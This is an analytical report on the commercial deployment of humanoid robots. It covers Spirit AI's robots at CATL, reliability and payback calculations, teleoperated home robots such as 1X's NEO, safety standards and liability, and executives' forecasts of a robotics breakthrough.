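In December 2025 CATL announced that its Zhongzhou plant in Luoyang had started using Spirit AI's Moz1 robots, which CATL calls Xiao Mo. The robots carry out the last functional test before a battery pack leaves the line. The test involves connecting high-voltage plugs at exact positions on each pack, according to Tang in *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*. Workers who did this by hand risked electric arcs, and the quality of their work varied. The job is awkward for a fixed machine because the wiring is flexible, the connectors sometimes shift and the packs come in several models. Moz1's VLA model uses camera images to adjust the robot's grip.

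CATL described this as the first battery-pack line to use humanoids "at scale", and Gasgoo's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing* (2025) repeated the phrase. Caixin wrote that CATL had "begun testing" the robots and called the effort a cautious push. CATL had not yet disclosed the robots' cost or any broader plans for them, so "testing" seems the more accurate word for December 2025.

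The claims about success don't quite match. *World's largest EV battery maker CATL rolls out humanoid robots* (Phan, 2025) says CATL reported a success rate of 99 percent. Spirit AI put it at over 99 percent for handling flexible wire harnesses. *Spirit AI Secures Nearly CNY 2 Billion in Funding* (Zhang and Xing) describes "zero-fault" production of nearly a thousand batteries. If a robot succeeds at 99 percent of operations, its chance of completing a thousand without a failure is about 1 in 23,000. So either the true rate was higher, or "zero-fault" means that no faulty battery left the line after retries and human help. A thousand flawless attempts would suggest a success rate of at least 99.7 percent, but that would be a short run, since a robot handling one pack every five minutes would finish a thousand in three and a half days.

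The claims about the robots' speed differ mostly because some measure daily output and others measure pace. CATL said the robots tripled the daily workload compared with manual work. Spirit AI said only that they matched skilled workers' cycle times, and Zhang and Xing called their pace "comparable to or even faster than" that of skilled workers. According to Phan, the robots work at about human speed, but around the clock. At the same pace, a robot that never stopped would do three times as much as a person on an eight-hour shift, or twice as much as a person on a twelve-hour shift. The robot may therefore replace two or three people, but it doesn't make the line faster. All of these figures appear to come from CATL or Spirit AI, and both companies benefit from good results.

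CATL also has a robot from Galbot, a competitor of Spirit AI, on a battery line. The robot, called the S1, can lift 50 kilograms with its two arms and runs for eight hours, according to AutoTechInsight's *CATL partners Galbot to deploy humanoid robots on battery production line*. Using two suppliers suggests that CATL wants the robots themselves and isn't only supporting its stake in Spirit AI, though it has also invested in Galbot.

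### Tens of robots, or several hundred?

Reuters reported "tens" of Moz1 robots at CATL and JD.com combined, in the version of its story that AsiaOne ran. But Han told Bloomberg that Spirit AI had several hundred units in use across China, according to AInauten's digest.

Both numbers can be right. The digest mentions robots delivering paper and shredding documents in offices, so Han was probably counting customers other than CATL and JD.com. He may also have included robots that record training data or belong to laboratories. Reuters' figure is better evidence of demand because Reuters names the customers, whereas the digest doesn't say who has the other robots or whether anyone pays for them.

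People also remotely control at least some of the robots deployed at JD.com. Reuters reported that the robots were on production lines, but other reports describe them making coffee and demonstrating products in shops. Gasgoo's *Spirit AI, JD Group Form Strategic Partnership* describes teleoperators controlling the robot remotely as it picks up cups, grinds beans and makes espresso. Meanwhile, the robot records camera images, joint movements and forces for training Spirit AI's models.

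With one operator per robot, the shop saves no labour, because a person still does the barista's work from somewhere else. Spirit AI gets useful training data from a real shop, but this is closer to data collection than to a robot doing a job. The agreement runs until 2029, and the partners also plan to explore sorting and dispensing medicines in JD.com's pharmacies, where mistakes would be far more serious than in a coffee shop.

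### Ten calls for help in a shift

A robot that does 1,000 operations in a shift with 99 percent success fails ten times. If a person needs five minutes to free it, finish the operation and restart it, the ten failures take 50 minutes, or about a tenth of an eight-hour shift. The yearly saving in wages is:

saving = k · W · (1 − N(1 − p)m / 480)

- k is the number of shifts the robot works each day.
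- W is the yearly wage of one worker.
- N is the number of operations per shift.
- p is the success rate.
- m is the number of minutes a person spends on each failure.
- 480 is the number of minutes in a shift.

The table uses a wage of 80,000 yuan, from the brokerage calculation that MERICS cites, and a robot price of 400,000 yuan, the middle of the range for Chinese industrial humanoids. It assumes the robot works at human speed.

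| Success rate | Failures per shift | Human help per shift | Time to pay back, one shift a day | Time to pay back, three shifts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 1 | 5 minutes | 5.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 99 percent | 10 | 50 minutes | 5.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95 percent | 50 | 250 minutes | 10.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 90 percent | 100 | 500 minutes | Never | Never |

At a 99 percent success rate, the robot pays for itself within two years only if it works day and night. Working three shifts instead of one matters much more than raising the success rate to 99.9 percent. At 90 percent, the rate Reuters reported for Spirit AI's robots in living rooms, the robot would need more than a full shift of human help, so having the person do the job would be cheaper.

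These results are optimistic because they leave out repairs, electricity, installation and the output lost while the robot waits. They also assume the helper is busy the rest of the time. One person could in theory look after nine robots that each need 50 minutes a shift, but a factory with only two would have to find that person other work nearby.

Stopping the whole line would be worse. If 20 people have to wait five minutes each time someone restarts the robot, ten failures waste 1,000 minutes of their time, more than two full shifts. The factory would lose more labour than the robot saved. It can avoid this by keeping a small stock of packs between stations or by letting the robot retry. Retries suit a test station because the test should reveal a badly connected plug before the pack leaves.

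A conventional machine is often the humanoid's tougher competitor. Most robots in Chinese factories are fixed and do a single job very precisely, MERICS notes. A fixed machine that failed once in 10,000 operations would need help only once every ten shifts. If it cost the same as the humanoid and worked at the same speed, it would save a factory running three shifts a day about 25,000 yuan a year in human help. The humanoid would be the better purchase only if product changes forced the factory to spend more than that each year on refitting the fixed machine. That is plausible for several battery models with flexible wiring, but unlikely for a part that stays the same for years.

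Robots built for one kind of work can also be mobile. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a one-armed warehouse robot, has unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week. If it succeeded with 99 percent of them, it would need help about 8,000 times a week, so work on this scale probably requires a much higher success rate.

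### Bosch and the Moz2

In May 2026 Spirit AI signed an agreement with the Chinese arm of Bosch, the German industrial supplier. Spirit AI will spend two years recording data and training its models in Bosch's factories and logistics centres in China, and Bosch will supply parts such as actuators and sensors, according to CnTechPost's *Spirit AI partners with Bosch to accelerate embodied AI deployment in China*. The partners also plan to put robots to work at industrial sites, but CnTechPost gives no number or date.

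Bosch was not among the industrial shareholders that Zhang and Xing listed in February, so a large order from it would be good evidence of demand. But so far, Bosch's role is mainly to provide places where the robots can learn and to sell components to the robots' maker.

The Moz2, which Spirit AI showed at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, is meant for commercial services, the second stage in Gao's order. It has 32 degrees of freedom, a wheeled base that can move in any direction, folding legs and three-fingered hands. Users can attach delivery trays or inspection equipment with magnets. Spirit AI wants it to stock supermarket shelves, make deliveries in hotels, inspect buildings and guide visitors round exhibitions. For now, the company is refining how the robot interacts with people and testing the user experience, Gasgoo reported.

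These jobs vary greatly in difficulty. A robot that stocks shelves has to handle hundreds of products of different shapes while customers walk past, but one that guides visitors mostly has to talk and avoid bumping into people. Commercial service work could therefore grow quickly without much progress in the robot brain. Counterpoint estimates that reception and guide work already accounts for slightly more humanoids than manufacturing and warehouses combined. Gao's expectation that factories will come before services holds better for work that needs skilled hands than for robots in general.

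### Paid work and trials elsewhere

AgiBot has a commercial contract and a fairly well-described trial. In 2025 it signed a contract for what the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) calls China's first large-scale commercial deployment of industrial embodied robots. Phan put the planned number at nearly 100 robots across car-parts plants, the kind of customer Han recommends. In a livestreamed test the month before the signing, a team of AgiBot's wheeled A2-W robots moved over 800 boxes per shift between assembly stations.

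The trial took place at a tablet factory in Nanchang belonging to Longcheer, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. Eight AgiBot robots loaded, unloaded and moved products day and night from 23 to 28 June 2026, with an accuracy of one millimetre, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). AgiBot reported 100 percent success in telling good products from faulty ones, but the article doesn't give the number of products. Yao Maoqing said the trial showed robots performing actual production. However, it was a validation run, and eight robots working for six full days total only 1,152 robot-hours.

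UBTech's numbers are larger but harder to interpret. It took 1.4 billion yuan in humanoid orders in 2025 and expected to be able to make more than 10,000 industrial humanoids in 2026, according to Shenzhen Government Online. At 300,000 to 500,000 yuan each, the orders would amount to roughly 2,800 to 4,700 robots, but some came from centres that record training data. UBTech's factory work has included a trial of dozens of robots at the carmaker Zeekr. Such trials at car plants usually last under a month and involve simple, repetitive tasks, according to Caixin's digest. Airbus has bought UBTech's Walker S2 to explore uses in aircraft manufacturing, so some of the robots UBTech sells are still experiments for the buyer.

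American companies are at a similar stage. Figure says its robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for about 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, making this one of the longer trials. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO would pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them, so Apptronik would bear more of the risk if the robots need too much help.

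Agility's recent projects are tests, including a pilot with the farm-machinery maker AGCO (The CODEW, *Autonomous & Robotics Watch*, 2026) and an 18-month contract for aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base (AIAIAI.FYI, *Robotics & physical AI*). Tesla has only just begun making its Optimus humanoid in California, Owens reported in October (*Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Elon Musk said customer shipments could be ready in 2027.

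### Has Gao's window already opened?

Gao told Reuters that the next one to two years would be the "initial window" for industrial use. At the time, his own robots had been at CATL for nine months and AgiBot's commercial contract was a year old. Paid factory work had already begun, so his statement is a forecast only if it means that such work will spread by September 2028. He gave no number for that growth.

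Humanoids seem likely to spread somewhat further in factories. Yao expects large-scale deployment there in 2026 and 2027, and Han said in 2025 that companies could start earning money from narrow uses within two to three years. But Counterpoint's estimates imply that makers shipped only about 2,900 humanoids for manufacturing worldwide in the first half of 2026, while China alone makes hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. Zhan Kun, who runs AgiBot's supply chain, said the main limit on adoption had shifted from the capacity to build robots to finding enough uses that make commercial sense.

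Success in factories is weak evidence that Gao's GPT-3 milestone is near. A robot at that level would attempt a new task as soon as someone described it. The robots at CATL can handle a moved connector or a different battery model, which a rigidly programmed machine could not, but these are variations within one job. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running and one to two weeks for each later copy. The faster setup is valuable to customers, but each copy repeats a known task.

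CATL could test for this by having one of its robots do an unfamiliar job at the same plant, such as sorting loose cables into crates, without retraining it. Even if the robot could only connect plugs, CATL might still have good reason to buy more.

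## Why might homes take at least eight years?

Counting eight years from the September 2026 interview puts robots in homes in late 2034 at the earliest. The two Reuters versions describe that milestone differently. *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027* refers to robots' "deployment in homes", which could mean the first few sales. The version that AsiaOne ran refers to robots "becoming useful around the house", which is much harder. Neither version specifies how many homes would have to have a robot, and the meaning of the estimate depends heavily on that number.

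| Meaning | What would count | Position at the end of 2026 | How the estimate looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sales | A household can order a humanoid | Possible since October 2025 | Wrong |
| Useful help | A robot does several daily chores by itself in a home that is new to it | No public test shows this | Plausible, perhaps too cautious |
| Common ownership | One home in ten has a robot | Almost no homes have one | Probably too optimistic |

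### A humanoid that comes with an operator

In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid that costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. 1X says orders filled its first year's capacity of 10,000 robots within five days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. But an order required only a refundable $200 deposit, so 10,000 orders would bring in $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer bought the robot at full price.

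Sifted reported that 1X promised its first American deliveries in 2026 and sales elsewhere from 2027. In May 2026 its Californian factory was in full production, but 1X was keeping the robots for internal use and research. The first private customers were due to get theirs by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

NEO probably won't do much by itself. 1X promises "basic autonomy" at first on its product page, *NEO*. According to The Robot Report, the robot can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For harder chores, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. OODA Loop noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work without help at launch. In October 2026, the Russian magazine Computerra still described NEO as working under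 an operator in a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*).

The best-known independent test of NEO is a year old. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot in October 2025, and an operator controlled it for every task. It took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025). Folding a shirt took two minutes, and NEO nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) called the product "nothing but a scam" and quoted those details.

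The company told a reporter about its operators before selling anything, so "scam" is too strong. But the test weakens the idea that data is the main thing home robots lack. A person was doing the seeing and deciding, so the five minutes at the dishwasher must have been due to the hands, the body or the remote controls rather than a poor robot brain. A trained model might do better than the operator, since robots that practise can become faster than their human teachers, but it would still have to use the same body.

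1X has since improved the hands, which now sense touch and control their force. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) judged that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

### Figure and the Chinese makers

The American company Figure is further from selling a home robot. In early 2025 it said its software was advancing so fast that it would start testing in homes that year instead of two years later, according to EMARKETER's *Figure AI to start testing humanoid robots in homes*. That autumn it unveiled the Figure 03. eWeek's *Is Figure 03 the ‘Model T’ moment for robots?* reported that the robot kept dropping laundry and could not pick it up during a visit by TIME magazine, and that chief executive Brett Adcock admitted Figure was "not there yet". The Decoder noted that the robot had no price, sale date or independent test results at launch.

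According to Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot*, Figure's goal for 2026 was to put a robot in an unfamiliar home and have it work usefully for days with minimal human help. Figure also planned to have a small number of robots in early home tests that year. Either the tests announced for 2025 slipped, or they were too small to complete this early stage. Another American company, Sunday, planned a home trial for late 2026 after collecting data with special gloves in more than 500 households, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*.

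Chinese makers already sell humanoids that a family could afford, but not for housework. Unitree announced its R1 in July 2025 at 39,900 yuan, and that October the Beijing company Noetix offered the 94-centimetre-tall Bumi for 9,998 yuan (about $1,400). Both are meant mostly for learning, entertainment and programming. In January 2026 the Shenzhen company SwitchBot showed a household robot, which OODA Loop described as reportedly the most affordable of its kind. The Next Web reported that Unitree's founder has defined what a household robot should be able to do, but that the company has set no date for one.

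Spirit AI's 90 percent success rate covers only simple tasks in structured living rooms. The company's best-documented activity in real homes is recording people doing chores.

### Which obstacles would more data remove?

More data would help most with unfamiliar rooms. Drawers stick, taps turn different ways and people leave shoes in the hall, but a model trained on enough kitchens should cope better with a new one. The success rate of Xiaomi's robots in unfamiliar rooms rose from 26 to 75 percent as their training data grew. However, those robots were only tidying, and Figure hasn't yet shown that its robot can manage toys, pets or a cramped kitchen.

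Rare chores are harder to cover. AgiBot's 30,000 hours of recordings included 824 hours of wiping and 16 of working a zip, and its robots failed at every zip. The company would need more than 1.5 million hours of the same mix of recordings to get 824 hours of zips. It could record zips deliberately in far fewer hours, but only because it knows that zips are a problem. More data would reduce this obstacle but not remove it, because nobody can list in advance everything that will happen in a million homes, and some of it, such as a pan catching fire, is dangerous to record.

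A home usually has nobody who can repair a robot, while a factory has trained staff nearby. Suppose a household robot makes 200 separate movements a day, such as gripping a plate or opening a door, and 99 percent succeed. It would still fail twice a day, perhaps while everyone is at work. A remote operator can rescue it from some of those failures, but not if it has fallen where it can't get up. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) notes that NEO sometimes falls over.

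Operators also cost money. If an operator costs $20 an hour, NEO's $499 monthly fee pays for about 25 hours, or 49 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. Giving 10,000 homes an hour of help a day would take 1,750 operators working 40 hours a week. More data would help with this problem, because better models would reduce the hours of help needed.

A better robot brain would not stop parts wearing out. 1X rates the drives that move NEO's joints for 2 million cycles at normal load, with a one-day service to replace them. NEO runs for about four hours on a charge, and a joint that bends once every five seconds for four hours a day would reach that limit in just under two years. In a 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which KrASIA published in English, Han listed hands, balance on two legs, battery life and touch sensors among humanoids' remaining hardware problems, and said,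 "None of these can be solved by AI alone."

Collecting more data makes the privacy problem worse. A home robot's cameras go wherever it works, and an operator has to see through them, so someone at the company would have a view into the owner's home, as New Atlas pointed out. 1X lets owners mark rooms as off limits, blur people's faces and control when an operator can connect. But its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Stern, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." Families who refuse would still get updates trained on other homes, so the product can improve as long as enough customers agree. But those who agree are probably not typical, and the robot may learn less about the homes of people who value privacy.

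At this price, a robot could pay for itself if it truly replaced a human cleaner. Fortune (2025) calculated that weekly cleaning visits, at the upper end of the going rate, would cost $20,000 in under two years. But a cleaner, unlike the robot, doesn't need a second person watching through a camera to do the bathroom, and many households don't pay for a cleaner at all. Although data can make a robot worth more to its owner, companies have to redesign the motors and hands and build a lot of them to make them cheaper.

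### What happens when a balancing robot stops?

Gao told Reuters that Spirit AI's robots brake automatically if they meet too much force. This works well for the Moz1 because its wide wheeled base keeps it upright when the motors stop. A robot on two legs has to keep moving its joints to stay standing. If its software cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto someone nearby.

The speed of such a fall is easy to estimate. If a robot of height L topples like a stiff, uniform pole, the top of its head reaches the floor at this speed:

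v = √(3gL)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. NEO is 1.68 metres tall, which gives a speed of about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. It weighs 30 kilograms and would fall with about as much energy as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 5 metres. A robot that bends its knees as it falls would do less harm.

1X has tried to limit the damage with a light body, soft padding and covered joints that can't pinch fingers. It also gives NEO a "HIC" below 250. HIC is the head injury criterion, a measure from car crash tests:

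HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) · [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

- a(t) is the acceleration of the head, in multiples of gravity.
- t₁ and t₂ are the start and end, in seconds, of the part of the impact that gives the highest value.
- The integral runs from t₁ to t₂.

An impact that accelerates the head at 50 times gravity for a hundredth of a second scores about 177. American crash tests allow 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a one-year-old, so 1X's figure of 250 is reassuring. But 1X doesn't specify whether the figure refers to a swinging arm, a full fall or some other impact. The measure also doesn't cover burns, cuts or a frail person tripping over the robot.

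More data would teach a robot to fall less often and to keep away from a crawling baby, but it won't reduce the harm a 30-kilogram robot could do if it fell on someone. This risk matters most for elderly and disabled people, who might also gain the most from a helper. 1X eventually wants NEO to assist them, but admits that it is still refining those uses, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

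### Safety standards and liability

Two international standards cover parts of the problem. ISO 13482, published in 2014, deals with personal care robots, including mobile ones that fetch and carry things in a home. It requires the maker to identify hazards, reduce them by design and warn users about the rest. ISO 10218 is for industrial robots, and its 2025 revision limits how hard a robot working beside people may press or hit each part of the body. Those limits come largely from tests that measured when pressure became painful for 100 healthy adults, so they are a poor guide for a toddler or an 85-year-old.

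In 2025, an ISO group began drafting ISO 25785-1, a new standard for machines that must keep their balance. The group has to settle questions that older rules could mostly ignore, such as what counts as a safe stop and how far away people should stand in case the robot falls. The standard covers industrial robots, so homes would need further rules. A factory can mark out a zone around a humanoid and train everyone who enters it, but neither is realistic in a family kitchen.

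The lack of a dedicated standard doesn't make home humanoids illegal. Companies don't need general safety approval to sell a household robot in the United States, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous products. The European Union requires consumer products to be safe, and its new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, the year 1X hopes to start selling abroad. The Next Web reports that European robot companies see such rules as an advantage, because investors can predict what compliance will involve.

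If a robot drops a pan of hot oil on a visitor, liability depends partly on who was controlling it.

- **The robot's own software.** The maker is the most likely defendant. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. The injured person has to show a defect, harm and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. American states also hold makers liable for defective products, though disputes over design often turn on whether a safer one was reasonable.
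- **A 1X operator.** The visitor could argue that the operator was negligent. Employers are normally liable for what their staff do at work, so the claim would again reach 1X.
- **The owner.** NEO's owner can also control it from a phone and headset. An owner who did so carelessly could be liable, as could one who ignored a safety warning.

Chinese law, which would apply to Spirit AI's first household customers, likewise makes producers liable for harm from defective products. The law in all these places can already handle a first accident, but insurers lack a record of how often accidents happen, and small trials can't provide one. To be 95 percent confident that a robot seriously injures people less than once per million hours, its maker would need about 3 million hours without a serious injury. That would take more than 20 years with 100 robots working four hours a day, or 75 days with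 10,000 robots.

Even that standard might be too low. If a robot works four hours a day and causes one serious injury per million hours, a single home would see one about every 685 years, but 49 million homes would see over 70,000 a year. Because injuries would be so rare in any one home, makers have to put robots in thousands of homes before they can tell whether the robots are safe enough. The sensible way to do that is slowly, starting with human operators, light robots and households without small children.

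### One person in ten

In his 2025 interview with 36Kr, Han said Spirit AI's long-term goal was for 10 percent of people to own a robot within a decade, or by about 2035. If household robots only become useful in 2034, they would have about a year to spread. The two statements are hard to reconcile, even though the 10 percent figure is a goal rather than a forecast and may include robots that people own for work.

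If he meant 10 percent of people in China, that would take about 140 million robots. If the world makes 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and all of them go to Chinese owners, makers would have to more than double their output every year to supply 140 million by the end of 2035. They would make about 78 million in the last year, more than the number of passenger cars the world now makes annually.

Spirit AI's own fundraising sheet from October 2025 gave a more modest figure of 10 percent of homes having an intelligent robot within 15 to 20 years. China has about 490 million households, so this would mean 49 million robots there by 2040 to 2045. From the same starting point, output would need to grow by a third to a half each year, which is demanding but has precedents in consumer electronics. These dates also fit the eight-year estimate if robots first become useful around 2034 and then take another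 decade to spread.

Robot vacuum cleaners have succeeded in homes, but they took a long time to spread. The American company iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 for about $200. The company took roughly two decades to sell 50 million home robots worldwide, about enough for one in ten homes in China.

The Roomba avoided almost every obstacle that NEO faces. It did one job, and missing a patch of floor did no harm. It was too low to fall over and too light to hurt anyone badly, and its owner could free it from a cable by picking it up. Privacy was the exception once such machines had cameras and internet connections. One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums, according to a Fortune headline. The Roomba's popularity did not guarantee iRobot a lasting business, and Fortune described the company as bankrupt.

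This suggests that a specialized robot could reach homes sooner than a general humanoid. A wheeled machine that only picked up, washed and folded clothes could be useful years before any robot could do whatever a family asked. It is unclear whether such a machine would count as "entering homes" in Gao's sense, since he was talking about humanoids with general robot brains.

### Is eight years too long, or too short?

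The best argument that eight years is too long starts with the speed of recent progress. GPT-2 did not exist eight years before Gao's interview. On one set of 16 tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's best model doubled in the two months to November 2026. Wang Xingxing of Unitree defines the "ChatGPT moment" as a robot doing about 80 percent of what it is asked in an unfamiliar home. In October he said it was one to two years away, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). If he is right, robots will have this ability by 2028, six years before Gao's company expects them in homes.

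Companies also don't have to wait for full autonomy before selling robots. Operators can take over when the robots fail, while the robots record the failures, and the first customers will tolerate many mistakes. 1X plans to be able to build more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. It also says in a press release that a new world model lets its NEO robot act across "countless scenarios" and adapt to rapid changes in its surroundings, though a press release is weak evidence of how the robot performs. On this view, a robot that handles laundry, dishes and tidying in most homes could be on sale by about 2030.

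"At least eight years" would still be correct if robots took twenty years to reach homes, so the argument against it is that it makes 2034 sound likelier than it is. The most reliable parts of that argument don't depend on guesses about AI. A robot has to work for years without a technician, at a price families will pay, and its makers have to gather millions of hours of safety records from real homes. AgiBot's results suggest that going from 90 to 99 percent success could take billions of hours of training data unless robots can practise on the job. 1X has also agreed to supply up to 10,000 NEOs between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, for uses such as logistics and healthcare, so even a maker of home robots is looking to businesses for much of its early demand.

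A wheeled robot that does a few chores with nobody at risk seems likely to arrive before 2034. A humanoid that a parent could leave alone with a toddler and a hot stove may well take more than eight years, because it needs better hands, a safe way to stop and a long safety record as well as a better brain.

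## Do other forecasters agree, and how good have such forecasts been?

Gao's mid-2027 date is earlier than nearly every other forecast for robot brains, but it is for an easier milestone. Most other Chinese executives have forecast a ChatGPT moment, and their most recent dates run from late 2027 to 2031. Forecasters outside China have more often forecast when robots will be able to work in homes.

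Wang Xiaogang, chairman of ACE Robotics, has given the earliest firm date for a ChatGPT moment. In August 2026 he told Laurie Chen (2026) of Reuters that he expected it by the end of 2027, with broad commercial use four to five years later. Wang He, founder of Galbot, predicted 2028 in a conference speech that 吴 and colleagues covered. In July Irving Chen of Unitree gave a range of two to five years. Nikkei Asia reported that he expected small trials to dominate through 2027 and commercial deployment to follow by 2030.

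Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba's maker, iRobot, and later sold thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories, is one of the best-known sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions, which he has scored every year since. He predicted that no robot able to get around almost any American home would be on sale before 2030, or at an affordable price before 2035. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he wrote that even those dates were "in real danger", because nobody had yet shown such a robot in a laboratory. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), he predicted that robots' usable dexterity would still be "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036.

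Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is far more optimistic. In a September 2025 podcast interview, he gave 2030 as his median estimate for when robots will be able to run a household by themselves. Ken Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years measured how much data robots lacked, and he didn't mean it as an arrival date.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
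| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | August 2026 | ChatGPT moment | By the end of 2027 |
| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | August 2026 | Broad commercial use | About the end of 2031 to the end of 2032 |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | October 2026 | ChatGPT moment, if progress is fast | October 2027 to October 2028 |
| Wang He, Galbot | August 2026 | ChatGPT moment | About 2028 |
| Irving Chen, Unitree | July 2026 | "GPT moment" | July 2028 to July 2031 |
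| Han Fengtao, Spirit AI | August 2026 | ChatGPT moment | By August 2029 |
| Gao Yang, Spirit AI | About August 2025 | GPT-3.5-like phase | About August 2029 |
| Sergey Levine, Physical Intelligence | September 2025 | Robots run a household by themselves | 2030 |
| Rodney Brooks | January 2018 | Robot on sale that can get around almost any American home | Not before 2030, or 2035 if affordable |

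The Chinese forecasts cluster around 2028, but they are weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be. Wang Xingxing and Wang He spoke at the same conference on the same day, and Wang Xiaogang talked to Reuters the day after. These executives hear each other's speeches and pitch to many of the same investors. They also define the breakthrough differently, even when they use similar percentages.

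Some American executives have sounded more doubtful. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which one founder after another tried to calm expectations at an industry event. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the home-robot company Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's failed handheld computer, the Newton, as the right idea before the technology was ready.

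### Do Spirit AI's own dates fit together?

ChatGPT came out two and a half years after GPT-3. If robots reach Gao's milestone in mid-2027 and their ChatGPT moment takes equally long to follow, it will come around the end of 2029.

That is close to the company's other forecasts. Han's three-year forecast, which AInauten took from his Bloomberg interview, runs to August 2029. Gao's earlier forecast of a GPT-3.5-like phase in four years gives about the same month, or slightly sooner, because his KrASIA interviewer was quoting a prediction he had already made. ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model, so the two founders were describing nearly the same stage. If the count stops at early 2022, when the GPT-3.5 model finished training, the robot equivalent would arrive in early 2029, leaving Han a few months to turn it into a product.

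Gao's two interviews are therefore consistent, and they don't show that he became more optimistic between them. The dates could still all be wrong, because they come from two people who run the same company, and there is no particular reason why robots should need the same 30 months as language models. Robots might need less time, because engineers now know how OpenAI turned a clumsy model into a helpful one, or more time, because a company has to build a lot of robots before it can reach a lot of customers.

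The calculation puts Spirit AI's implied ChatGPT moment later than its rivals' forecasts, two years after Wang Xiaogang's and more than a year after Wang Xingxing's latest best case, although its mid-2027 date attracted headlines as a bold forecast.

It may also explain the eight-year wait for homes. If Wang Xiaogang's four to five years for broad use start at the end of 2029, they finish between the end of 2033 and the end of 2034. Eight years from the Reuters interview is September 2034, which is within that range. The match may be a coincidence, since Wang was talking about businesses and homes are harder. But a forecaster could get roughly eight years by adding two ordinary delays, one for better software and one for getting it to customers, without estimating how much household data is missing.

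### How Wang Xingxing's forecast moved

Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing has made at least four forecasts in 14 months. The first appears in The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025), and the second in CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026). The news site The Paper reported his two latest forecasts, as well as the slower scenario he gave in 2025.

| Made in | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
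|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One to three years: August 2026 to August 2028 | Three to five years: August 2028 to August 2030 |
| April 2026 | Two to three years: April 2028 to April 2029 | No figure |
| 20 August 2026 | Two to three years: August 2028 to August 2029 | Five to ten years: August 2031 to August 2036 |
| 12 October 2026 | One to two years: October 2027 to October 2028 | No figure |

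Between the two August speeches, he pushed back his earliest date by two years and his latest by six. The Next Web said the new range was wide enough to fit almost any outcome. Less than eight weeks later, he brought the earliest date forward by ten months.

Wang had a good reason for the last change. OpenAI had released GPT-6 in the meantime, and he said Unitree had tried it on all kinds of robots with very good results. Independent tests that autumn also found that general language models controlled robots surprisingly well. According to China Daily, Wang added that GPT-7, due in 2027, might completely remove the current bottlenecks. But this means his date now depends partly on a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

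His order of markets hasn't moved away from Gao's. In October he still expected industry and business services to use robots sooner than homes.

Wang Xiaogang has also become slightly more optimistic. In March 2026, CnTechPost reported that he thought robots needed about two more years, or until about spring 2028. By August he had moved the date to the end of 2027. His company's data target had also grown, from 10 million hours by 2027 to tens of millions within two years.

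None of these forecasts comes with a test that would settle it. Gao Jiyang, the founder of Galaxea, made a forecast that is easier to check. He told the August conference that teaching a robot a long task takes about ten hours of further training, and that the industry could cut this to one hour in 2027. A customer could time the training, provided the customer and Gao agreed on the task and on how well the robot had to do it.

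### What the forecasters stand to gain

Most people who forecast an early breakthrough are also raising money. Wang Xiaogang told Laurie Chen that he wanted to list ACE Robotics "as early as permitted". Chinese rules typically require at least three financial years of operation before a listing, and ACE dates from July 2025, so it probably can't list before 2028. A ChatGPT moment at the end of 2027 would be well timed for that listing.

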